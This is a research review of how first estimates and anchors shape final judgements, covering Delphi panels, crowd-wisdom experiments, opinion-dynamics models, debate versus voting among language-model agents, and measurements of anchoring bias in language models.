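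The feedback organisers give seems to matter a good deal. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had two groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and revise their answers. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles led people to change more answers and made the group significantly more accurate, but telling people which percentile their own answer fell in did not. In an experiment Rowe and Wright published in 1996, people who read other panellists' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

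### Who changes and who holds

A panel's average can improve without anyone learning a new fact if the best-informed panellists keep their estimates while the others move toward the average. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and three panellists say 110, 200 and 290, for an average of 200. If all of them move halfway to the average, their estimates become 155, 200 and 245, and the average stays at 200. If the panellist who said 110 keeps that estimate and the others move halfway, the average falls to 185. If only that panellist moves halfway, the average rises to 215.

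Panellists' reluctance to move from their first estimates doesn't harm the group's average if they are all equally reluctant, and it improves the average if those who know more are more reluctant. Writers on Delphi call panellists who keep to their estimates holdouts and those who move swingers. Most panels report a median, however, and the median doesn't change when panellists only move towards it, because nobody crosses it. For it to change, some panellists have to move past it, and they are more likely to do so because of a reason or a fact than because they want to be nearer the middle.

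There is some evidence that better-informed panellists do stay closer to their first answers. In their 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that panellists whose first answers were more accurate changed them less. This may simply be because accurate panellists are already close to the group's median when the median is good, and so have little reason to move. Scheibe and colleagues found that the proportion of people who moved towards the most common rating grew with their distance from it. But Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that how much people changed depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the group's median. They had not been told the true answer, so those who were badly wrong must have had some sense that they were.

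In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people answered multiple-choice questions, with the option of saying "I am not sure" for a reasonable payoff, and then saw other people's answers. Most of the group's learning came from those who had first admitted that they didn't know. People who had committed to a wrong answer learned less. This doesn't prove that giving an answer made them stubborn, because they may have differed from the start; someone who admits ignorance is probably readier to listen. The result does suggest letting panellists abstain in the first round.

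Panelists' confidence is an unreliable guide to who should keep their original estimate. Bolger and colleagues found that less confident people were no more likely to change their answers, although an earlier study of Australian football forecasts had found that they were. Job titles are not a much better guide. O'Brien cites a study of future home communications services in which 26 experts and 25 housewives gave remarkably similar forecasts, and most of the other comparisons he found had similar results. Knowledge of the particular question does help a panel, but the organisers usually can't tell who has it.

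### Real-time Delphi

Conventional Delphi studies take weeks. In real-time Delphi, which Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease described in 2006, panellists log on to a website whenever they like, see a summary of the answers so far and revise their own as often as they want. Unless the software makes people answer before it shows them anything, there is no independent first round. The first few panellists answer more or less alone, and everyone after them sees a running average of the earlier answers.

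Gnatzy and colleagues (2011) compared real-time with conventional Delphi studies and found no significant difference in the final results. This is only weak evidence against early answers carrying extra weight, because early answers could raise later estimates on some questions and lower them on others, leaving the overall results much the same. In a better test, researchers would plant randomly chosen early answers.

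*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested how an early rating affects later ones. On a news website where readers voted comments up or down, randomly chosen comments received a single initial positive vote. The next reader was 32% more likely to add a positive vote, and the comments' final scores were about 25% higher on average. A single negative vote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. People may be more careful when estimating a quantity than when voting on comments, which is a matter of taste. Still, the experiment shows that one early vote can change the final score and that later voters don't reliably correct it.

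### Open discussion and connected crowds

Dalkey also compared anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion. Feedback improved the group's estimates more often than not, whereas discussion tended to make them worse. Three later experiments that all began with private estimates produced results that seem at first to conflict on whether people should see other people's answers.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, put 144 Swiss students in groups of twelve and paid them for accurate answers to questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student estimated every quantity five times. Between estimates, they saw either the group's average or everyone's individual answers, depending on the condition. In a control condition they saw nothing, to account for the effect of answering five times. When students saw other people's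 answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not get significantly better.

The finding that diversity fell is often taken to mean that the crowd got worse. The arithmetic is less alarming:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

If members' estimates move closer together and the average stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall. Simon Farrell made this point in a reply to the Lorenz study, where he showed that individual students had become more accurate. The convergence harms people who use the answers afterwards, because twelve people who agree after seeing one another's figures appear to have made twelve independent estimates. In the Lorenz experiment, the truth was also more likely to lie near the edge of the narrower range of estimates or outside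 it.

*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that influence could improve the average itself. In an online experiment, 1,360 people gave a private estimate and then revised it twice. In decentralised networks, each person saw the average answer of their neighbours, and everyone had the same small number of neighbours. The group's mean became more accurate because, as in the example of the three panellists, people whose first estimates were more accurate revised them less and so had more influence. In centralised networks, everyone could see the same central person's answer, and the group moved towards it. This made the mean more accurate when the central person's estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and less accurate when it wasn't.

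In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to privately answer general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The audience then split into groups of five, which discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of four of these group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of first estimates.

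The three results are compatible because the studies differed in what people exchanged and whose answers counted. The Swiss students exchanged only numbers, so their groups could at best reweight the estimates they already had. Becker's participants also saw only numbers, but in a large network with no central figure, the reweighting moved estimates toward the truth. The groups in Buenos Aires could exchange reasons, so someone who remembered that a tower has about a hundred storeys could correct four people at once. They also talked at separate tables rather than in a single discussion among everyone present, so a mistake accepted at one table did not spread to the others, and averaging over several tables reduced its effect.

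This also helps explain Dalkey's poor result for discussion. A single group talking face to face benefits from hearing its members' reasons, but its most dominant member can also sway it, much as in Becker's centralised networks. This explanation fits the evidence, but others could too, because the studies also differ in their questions, group sizes and ways of scoring accuracy.

### Protocols that begin with private estimates

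If reasons help and early numbers can mislead, the obvious procedure is for people to write down an estimate, talk, and then estimate again in private. Gustafson and colleagues (1973) called this estimate-talk-estimate and found it more accurate than individual estimates, discussion followed by an estimate, and a written procedure modelled on Delphi. The comparison with discussion followed by an estimate is valuable because the two procedures differ mainly in the private first estimate. The Delphi version's poor result is less informative because, as OBrien points out, its members received their written feedback in one another's presence, so they were hardly anonymous.

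The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more elaborate version for expert panels. Each expert first privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The experts then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to find out whether they understood the question in the same way and what evidence others have. They then make a second private estimate, and the organisers average these.

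Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef before the results were known. Group averages were almost always better than individual estimates, and the second round improved both. Some of the improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which is unrelated to anchoring. Every group began with private estimates, so the test doesn't show how much that step contributed.

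Software teams use planning poker to estimate how long a task will take. Each developer chooses a numbered card, and everyone reveals their cards simultaneously so that nobody can anchor on the first number spoken. The developers with the highest and lowest cards explain their estimates, and the team plays again until it agrees. Moløkken-Østvold and colleagues (2008) introduced the game for half of the tasks in a real software project. The agreed estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than the average of the same developers' first cards. But they were about as accurate as the estimates that single developers made in the ordinary way for the other half of the tasks. No team in the study shared its first numbers openly before discussing a task, so the study can't show whether simultaneous cards prevent anchoring.

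On forecasting websites, as in real-time Delphi, people who arrive late can copy the crowd. Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast world events, hides the community's forecast for a period after a question opens. The best evidence about this kind of rule comes from Estimize, a site where users forecast companies' earnings. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that users who looked at more public information, including other users' forecasts, put less weight on their private knowledge. Their own forecasts got better, but the consensus got worse because it included less of that knowledge.

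Because users choose what to look at, Da and Huang then worked with the site to restrict the information available for randomly selected companies and users. The consensus was more accurate when users forecast without seeing the others' estimates, and in November 2015 Estimize switched to a blind format for everyone. Individual forecasters, however, are more accurate when they can see the consensus, so a site that ranks users on their own accuracy gives them a reason to want information that makes the consensus worse.

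## Mathematical models of how first opinions shape final ones

Researchers in opinion dynamics write a rule for how each member of a group revises an opinion, then calculate the group's final opinions. They developed the classical rules for people and have recently begun fitting them to language models. The rules use simple arithmetic and show how much a first opinion can matter even when nobody reasons badly.

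### Averaging, with and without a return to the first opinion

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest rule in 1974. In every round, each member moves to a weighted average of the group's current opinions, including their own. The weights represent trust. They are never negative, add up to 1, and stay the same from round to round.

As an invented illustration, suppose three people start with estimates of 20, 30 and 100, which average 50. Each then gives the group mean a weight of 0.6:

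next estimate = 0.6 × group mean + 0.4 × own current estimate

After one round their estimates are 38, 42 and 70, and after two they are 45.2, 46.8 and 58. Eventually they converge on 50. The first estimates fully determine this answer, even though nobody is attached to their own.

In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen changed one term:

next estimate = 0.6 × group mean + 0.4 × own first estimate

The first round again gives 38, 42 and 70, but now the members stay there and never agree, because the mean is still 50 and the formula gives each of them the same number every round. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) presents this as a model of groups with stubborn members, in which the 0.6 is a member's susceptibility to the group.

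The two rules give identical results after one round, because a member's current estimate in that round is still the first one. An experiment with a single round of revision therefore can't distinguish people who keep returning to their first estimate from people who are slow to change their estimates. More rounds can, but they don't show why someone returns. The 0.4 could come from anchoring or from knowledge that produces the same number every time.

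Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, each final opinion is a weighted average of the first ones, with fixed weights. The 38, for example, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 100. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) uses this result to treat a group of language models as a weighted combination of their first answers, with weights that depend on the question.

Unequal stubbornness shifts the mean, as holdouts do on a Delphi panel. If the person at 100 never moves, the other two settle at 48 and 52, and the mean rises to about 66.7.

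### When members speak in turn

Both rules start from independent first estimates. Suppose instead that the same three people speak in turn. Each speaker after the first gives a weight of 0.4 to the average of the estimates already stated and 0.6 to their own private estimate.

| Order of private estimates | What they say | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 30, 20 | 100, 58, 43.6 | 67.2 |
| 20, 30, 100 | 20, 26, 69.2 | 38.4 |

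The private estimates and the weights are the same in both rows, but the group means differ by almost 29 points. The first speaker's private estimate makes up 56% of the group mean, the second's 24% and the third's 20%.

If the members then continue in simultaneous rounds under the DeGroot rule, with the weights used above, the mean stays at 67.2 or 38.4. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, members keep giving weight to their private estimates, so the mean moves back towards 50, closing 40% of the remaining gap each round. Attachment to a first estimate looks like a bias in an individual, but here it protects the group from the first speaker's influence, provided that members formed their estimates before anyone spoke.

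Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, showed with a formal model that a group's consensus can depend on speaking order even when the members are boundedly rational. Braun, Rafiee Rad and Roy, in *Anchoring as a structural bias of deliberation*, simulated groups that had to rank options and found the same among fully rational members. On average, speaking order affected the outcome more than the speakers' social influence, the popularity of their opinions or the similarity of the members. These models show that speaking order can have an effect without any flaw in the individual members, but they don't measure the size of that effect in real groups.

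### Why averaging cannot leave the first range

Under both rules, every new opinion is a weighted average of earlier opinions, with no negative weights, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. In the example, nobody can go below 20 or above 100, however many rounds they hold. Likewise, if three agents start out giving a diagnosis a probability between 50% and 60%, none of them can reach 61%.

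A group's final estimate should sometimes fall outside the range of its members' first opinions. Suppose three doctors each think a diagnosis is 50% likely, and each raises that to 60% after a different, independent test. Each test multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the three results together justify about 77%. Copies of one language model that read the same list of symptoms have no separate tests to pool, so a similar rise in their confidence would need a different explanation.

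### A pull towards a position nobody has stated

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, observed such climbs. In one run, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B started with nearly identical beliefs about a patient with COVID, and the probability of the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Averaging nearly identical opinions should have changed almost nothing. Pokharel and Dantu proposed that each agent also has a latent anchor, a fixed position that it never states and that keeps pulling its answers:

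next opinion = current opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − current opinion) + β × (latent anchor − current opinion)

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β is the strength of the anchor's. The model reduces to the DeGroot rule if β is 0, and to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule if the latent anchor is the agent's own first opinion. A latent anchor outside the range of first opinions can pull the group's opinions outside that range.

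They tested the model on ten diagnosis cases, each with 42 possible diseases. Three copies of a language model formed a ring. In each of five revision rounds, each copy read its own previous answer and one neighbour's, both with short explanations, then listed its top five diseases with probabilities. Three language models each ran every case three times, for a total of 90 runs.

Nobody can observe a latent anchor, so Pokharel and Dantu inferred it from how the opinions changed. They used least squares to fit α, β and the product of β and the anchor to those changes, then divided the product by β to get the anchor. The result is unreliable when β is close to zero.

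Adding parameters to a model nearly always improves its fit to the data used to set them. Each rule was therefore fitted to two repeats of a case and judged by how well it predicted the changes in the third. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative score means worse than that.

| Held-out fit | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Latent anchor |
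|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The latent anchor clearly improved predictions for Llama, made no real difference for Qwen and made them worse for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss follows the classical rules, but a score of 0.13 is weak evidence for this. For two of the three models, none of the rules predicted much.

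The estimated strength of the pull was about the same in all three models, but its target differed. Llama's latent anchors mostly lay well outside the range of its first opinions, and the probability of the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above that range in 77% of its runs, compared with about a quarter of runs for the other two models. So in Llama, the only model with good evidence for a latent anchor, the agents were drawn away from their first opinions rather than anchored to them.

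Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge several limits. Their positive result rests on one model and one task. They infer the anchor from answers and don't measure it inside the model, so calling it an "internal belief" is an interpretation. The confidence interval for an individual agent's β included zero in 46–87% of cases, depending on the model. The pull also didn't lead to better diagnoses. Llama ended on the right disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

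The third repeat concerned the same patient as the other two, so the test shows only that Llama's confidence moves in a similar way each time it discusses that patient. A latent anchor would produce this pattern, but so would agents becoming more confident whenever a neighbour agrees with them. A reflection control would help distinguish these explanations.

### Other attempts to fit the classical rules

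In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pull in discussions of contested topics. They gave each agent a stance, from opposed to in favour, and reminded it of that stance whenever it wrote a post. They fitted a rule with separate terms for the neighbours' opinions, the agent's first opinion and a position that depended only on the model and the topic. Adding the last term reduced the error in predicting the group's mean opinion by up to 88%. The researchers had assigned the first opinions, so a drift back to the model's usual position looks more like repeated knowledge, or a bias from training, than anchoring.

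He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, found that dialogues between models were largely consistent with the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, though Mistral Large fitted it worst. Five agents with assigned stances spent 20 rounds discussing what kind of person "Noah" was, and software scored the sentiment of each message. The estimated susceptibilities averaged between 0.82 and 0.98, depending on the model, so an agent's first opinion had an average weight of only 0.02 to 0.18.

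This conflicts less with the latent-anchor result than it seems. Noah is fictional, so the models had no prior information about him that could shift them from their assigned stances. The researchers also kept each agent's first opinion in its prompt, which built in some of the persistence that the rule describes. They fitted roughly 25 free parameters to fewer than 100 data points without testing the result on a new dialogue, so a good fit was easy to get.

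Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured single updates directly. In 73,080 exchanges, eight small models started from a known probability that a claim was true, read a peer's probability and gave a new one. The weight on the peer is 1 minus the weight on one's own estimate, as in the studies of advice. Averaging requires the peer's weight to be between 0 and 1, but some of the measured weights were negative, as when an agent at 60% drops to 55% after reading a peer's 70%. The models also tended to shift in one direction regardless of the peer's estimate, and the wording of the message changed the result.

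Dhayalkar then simulated groups of 10,000 agents using the measured updates. For four of the eight models, the groups became confident of false claims, regardless of which agents were connected. When every exchange shifts opinions slightly in the same direction, first opinions affect only how long the group takes to reach its final view. But real debates last a few rounds, so these shifts have far less time to add up. The largest of these models also had only 9 billion parameters.

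### Debate as a process that is neutral on average

The models so far describe how opinions change, but not whether they are correct. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, debate should not be expected to make answers more accurate, and that the benefit comes from voting.

Their model treats an agent's belief as a tally of points for each option. An agent with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 0.6. In each round, the agent reads the latest answers, including its own, and adds one point to an option for each answer that chose it. The theorem also requires an agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief among the agents whose answers it reads, which is the case when identical agents all read one another.

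Suppose there are five such agents. On average, three of them answer correctly, so each tally goes from 6 out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 0.6. The belief rises to 11 out of 15, or 0.73, if all five are right, and falls to 6 out of 15, or 0.4, if all five are wrong. The average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6. The belief therefore has the martingale property, and debate doesn't change each agent's expected accuracy.

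If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If they debate for one round before voting, the figure in this example drops to 67.5%, because they have all read the same five answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

The theorem implies that debate is neutral on average over many questions, but first answers still matter a great deal on any single question. If the first five answers all happen to be wrong, the belief drops to 0.4 and its expected value stays there, so an unlucky start tends to persist. Early answers also count for more than later ones, because the first five make up a third of the tally when they are added and the next five only a quarter.

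The theorem also covers a simple self-revision loop, in which an agent reads only its own last answer and treats it as fresh evidence. Its expected accuracy doesn't change, but its tally grows, so each later answer moves the agent less.

### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues compared voting with several forms of debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a vote on the first answers 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting and debate differed little when three GPT-4 agents did four of the tasks.

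Earlier studies found larger gains from debate, which may be partly due to how researchers extracted the answers. With an older extraction method, debate scored 75% on school maths problems and voting scored 67%. When Choi and colleagues made agents state their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting scored 94%.

They describe the agents' average accuracy as roughly constant across rounds, as the theorem predicts. Accuracy did stay at about 80% for Qwen on medical questions, but on formal logic it fell from 49% in the first debate round to 40% in the fifth. On arithmetic, agents averaged 54% in the first debate round, compared with 81% when working alone. Debate seems to have lowered accuracy there, which a neutral process would not do. Where accuracy stayed constant, agents may simply have kept their answers, so constant accuracy is weak evidence that they update as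 the model assumes.

Choi and colleagues also tried changing how agents revise their answers during debate. When they used the answer key to lock in any correct answer an agent gave, debate beat voting by a wide margin, but nobody has the key in practice. They then tested two versions that used the previous round's majority instead. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority. In the other, an agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised average accuracy for two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, just short of voting, which is roughly what one would expect because both make debate more like a vote.

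### Where the assumptions may fail

The tally counts answers and ignores the reasons given for them. If correct reasons are more persuasive than wrong ones, beliefs should drift towards the truth. *Debate or Vote* is therefore compatible with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate can beat a majority vote under other conditions, including that a correct answer is present at the start. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the two results together.

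*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy rises if answers are weighted by the agents' confidence and more confident agents are more likely to be right. More varied first answers make it more likely that the right answer is among them, but don't change the drift in expected accuracy. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the upward drift comes from each agent's private critique of its peers, provided the critiques favour the truth. Both results assume that agents have some ability to recognise a correct answer, which needs to be tested experimentally.

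Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that ability in *When Debate Helps*. They removed the stated answers from correct and incorrect explanations, matched the explanations for length and showed them to agents that could already see the same set of candidate answers. Correct explanations moved the agents further towards the right answer than incorrect ones did, for both models and both sets of questions. This is good evidence against the assumption that agents only count answers.

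The resulting gain in accuracy was modest, from 76.5% when a fixed procedure chose the final answer from the first answers to about 78.5% when it did so after three rounds of debate. Some of that gain may come from the extra turns the agents had to reconsider, rather than from reading one another's answers. The gain also varied by model. Debate did not improve on voting for Qwen2.5-3B, as the neutral theory predicts, but it did for the newer Qwen3-4B. Choi and colleagues' main results come from models of the older generation, so they may understate what current models gain from debate.

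Zhao and colleagues also break the gain over voting into three parts:

gain = (share of questions where the right answer was present but lost the vote × how often debate recovers it) + (share where nobody had it × how often debate finds it) − (share where the vote was right × how often debate spoils it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the right answer is among the first answers but loses the vote on 15% of questions. Debate recovers 30% of those, which adds 4.5 percentage points to accuracy. On another 10%, none of the first answers is right, and debate finds the right one 5% of the time, which adds 0.5 points. The vote is right on the remaining 75%, but debate changes 4% of those to wrong answers, which subtracts 3 points. The net gain over voting is 2 points.

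Since the vote is usually right, a group that rarely overturns a correct vote can still lose as many correct answers as it gains, even if it corrects a good share of the wrong votes. Zhao and colleagues tested four groups with OLMo-3-7B on competition maths. Each group had correct answers that the vote had missed on 3 to 6% of the questions, yet all four ended with lower accuracy than the vote on their own first answers.

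## Experiments that give a language model an outside number

Experimenters can choose the number an agent reads and test whether a different number changes its answer, which rules fitted to a discussion can't show. As in the human studies, they ask the same question with a high anchor, a low anchor or no anchor and compare the answers.

Human studies usually compare separate groups because a person who has seen a high number can't forget it before answering again with a low one. A language model starts fresh with each request, so the same model can answer under every condition hundreds of times. These repeated answers make small effects on a given question easy to detect, but they are little evidence of how the model would handle another question, so the number of questions matters more than the number of answers to each.

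Lou and Sun ran an early test in 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. According to Jhang, they found that the stronger models kept following the anchoring hints even when told to reason step by step or to ignore them. Huang and colleagues say the hints were facts and expert opinions, which deserve some weight.

### The SynAnchors questions

Huang and colleagues built a set of 100 test questions called SynAnchors. The model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions from human examples. People then looked up the true values and tried to keep only questions that common models couldn't answer correctly.

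Sixty of the questions ask whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor before asking for a figure. Every model except Qwen3-235B answered each of these questions 100 times with the high anchor and 100 times with the low one. Qwen3-235B gave only 30 answers per question because of the cost. A question counted as anchored if the two sets of answers differed by a statistically significant amount and the anchoring index was above 0.4. The other 40 questions follow a sentence containing an irrelevant number. These counted as anchored if the number made a significant difference and changed the answer by more than 20% on average.

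By these criteria, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the eleven models, was anchored on 60.5% of the questions, and GPT-4o on 27.3%. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had the lowest rates, 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22.0% for Qwen3-235B. On the higher-or-lower questions, the average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B, so several models were within or above the usual human range.

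Both measures can overstate anchoring. Huang and colleagues ignore the sign of the index, so a model that moves away from an anchor adds to the average instead of lowering it. Their measure for irrelevant numbers also counts changes in either direction. Some answers may have changed because of the extra sentence about a slot machine, whatever number it contained. Ruling that out requires a control sentence without a number.

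### Whether reasoning helps

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* and also found less anchoring in reasoning models. But the reasoning models in SynAnchors also differ from the others in size and training, so their better results may have little to do with reasoning.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, compared models more closely by matching each reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family, or with the same model with its reasoning turned off. The questions, taken from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), ask for an estimate on an 11-point percentage scale, either directly or after a comparison with a given value. The given value pulled all seven models' answers towards it by an average of 1.6 steps.

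Across anchoring and five other biases, no reasoning model was less biased than its counterpart, and models that reasoned for longer did not reliably anchor less. These results are decent evidence that reasoning doesn't eliminate anchoring, but weak evidence that it doesn't help at all, because there were only five anchoring questions and the amount of reasoning varied much less than Kraishan intended. The limits went up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at most. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit.

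The studies may disagree because they use different types of question. Many SynAnchors questions are factual, and reasoning can help a model recall or work out the answer, which reduces the anchor's influence. Kraishan's questions require estimates in management scenarios, where there is no fact to recall. If this explanation is right, reasoning reduces anchoring by making the model less uncertain, and would help little with judgement calls.

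### Attempts to reduce the pull

Huang and colleagues tested several remedies on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, the index covers only the higher-or-lower questions, while the share of anchored questions covers both kinds.

| Remedy | Llama: index | Llama: anchored | Qwen: index | Qwen: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 34.7% | 0.463 | 40.0% |
| Advice to think carefully | 0.368 | 36.8% | 0.470 | 43.0% |
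| Background facts | 0.410 | 50.5% | 0.418 | 40.0% |
| Extra turn to refine the answer | 0.368 | 38.4% | 0.557 | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased answers | 0.394 | 33.3% | 0.464 | 37.0% |
| Setting a standard before answering | 0.305 | 24.7% | 0.344 | 40.8% |

The last remedy, in which the model wrote down a standard to guide its thinking before answering, worked best. It lowered the index for both models but raised the share of irrelevant numbers that anchored Qwen from 35% to 50%, so Qwen's overall share did not fall.

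The extra turn is the remedy most similar to self-revision, and it made Qwen's anchoring worse. This may be because the conversation by then contained the model's own anchored answer as well as the original anchor, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Kraishan tried a simpler remedy, telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but only by about a tenth on average, and the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

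### Random numbers and reliable sources

Jhang presented the same numbers either as random or as coming from a reliable source, to separate anchoring from reasonable trust in a hint. AnchorBench, a 2026 test by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

Jhang's main anchoring test had 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. On average, numbers that the prompt described as random had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Qwen3-8B, a small open model running without reasoning, came close to adopting them, with an index of 0.946. The high anchors were 2.25 times the low ones, so this index means that Qwen's estimates were typically about 2.15 times as high after a high anchor as after a low one.

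Jhang also asked for five estimates with weights adding up to 1, and took their weighted average. This resembles averaging one person's repeated guesses, except that the model writes all five in a single reply, so the later ones can depend on the earlier ones. Qwen's index fell to 0.338, but the index for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Jhang doesn't identify the cause. Perhaps asking for five estimates makes a model that would otherwise copy the anchor produce other numbers too, but makes a model with a good answer add worse ones, some of them taken from the prompt.

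These indices are descriptive. Jhang registered the hypotheses in advance, then used a separate set of trial questions to decide which hypotheses to test formally on each model. Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash because they could already answer too many of the questions correctly, and ran no formal tests of any kind on Qwen. Sonnet and gpt-oss were formally tested for the pull of random numbers. Neither result was significant, but that doesn't show that the pull was zero.

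Because GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many of the answers, its small index is little evidence that it would resist an anchor on a question it couldn't answer. The same doubt applies to *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a study of pricing decisions. GPT-4o had an index of 13% and GPT-4.5 had an index of 6%, while the other models gave identical answers under both anchors. These other models may have resisted the anchors, or they may have used a fixed method to set a price.

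*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) cites earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, while unconfident models remained susceptible even when they were accurate. A fair test therefore has to use questions that the model is unsure about, as well as exclude those it answers correctly.

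There is some evidence that the source of a suggestion affects how much it influences models. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two options was better for someone. In several cases, a default that the prompt described as random barely changed their judgement, whereas advice from an informed adviser shifted it by more than five percentage points in all six model set-ups.

When a model grades work, an earlier grader's score could act as an anchor, but it may also carry real information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, by about 0.7 points. Scores generally fell further with this information than when the prompt only presented the task as a revision. But the prompt with the score information was longer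 and differed in more than the number, so the study doesn't isolate the number's effect.

### Less anchoring and better estimates

A remedy can weaken the influence of a number in the prompt without making the estimate more accurate. In later experiments, Jhang gave four models probability problems with exact answers. The average error was 5.1 percentage points when models gave a single answer, 7.8 when they gave several estimates, and 10.5 when they also gave weights. Recalculating the last set of replies with equal weights hardly changed the error, so the additional error came from asking for weights, not from using them in the average.

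The results differed on a simpler task, combining the success rates of two groups. There, several weighted estimates reduced the average error from 7.9 points to 2.1. Working through the arithmetic was more accurate on both tasks, with average errors of 0.8 and zero.

Jhang also asked the models to answer on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of in percentages. For problems stated in percentages, the share of replies that repeated one of the problem's numbers fell from 31% to under 1% with the new scale, but the average error rose by 6.8 points.

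### How the number takes effect inside a model

Measuring answers shows that a number influenced a model, but not how. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) examined the probabilities behind the answers of six small, older models. The questions resembled Tversky and Kahneman's, such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. For each question, the study calculated the model's probability of giving each answer from 0% to 100%, then used those probabilities to compute a weighted average answer. Replacing an anchor of 10 with one of 65 typically raised this average by about 7 points, an anchoring index of roughly 0.13.

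Valencia-Clavijo then estimated how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. The prompt had four parts: an opening scene, a comparison, the question and the anchor. With the anchor set aside, the other three can be present or absent in eight combinations, so

contribution of the anchor = average over the eight combinations of (log-probability with the anchor − log-probability without it)

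This contribution, averaged over all 101 answers, did not always change in the same direction as the estimate. In GPT-Neo-125M, higher anchors usually raised the estimate but often lowered the average contribution. This can happen because adding the same amount to the log-probability of every answer leaves the estimate unchanged, so the average contribution can rise or fall without moving the estimate. The method shows that the anchor text affects the model's output probabilities, but, as Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges, it doesn't identify the mechanism.

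A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Huang and colleagues disrupted this processing in Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions that had shown anchoring, then restored the original internal values at one place at a time to see which ones brought back the original answer. The values at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers.

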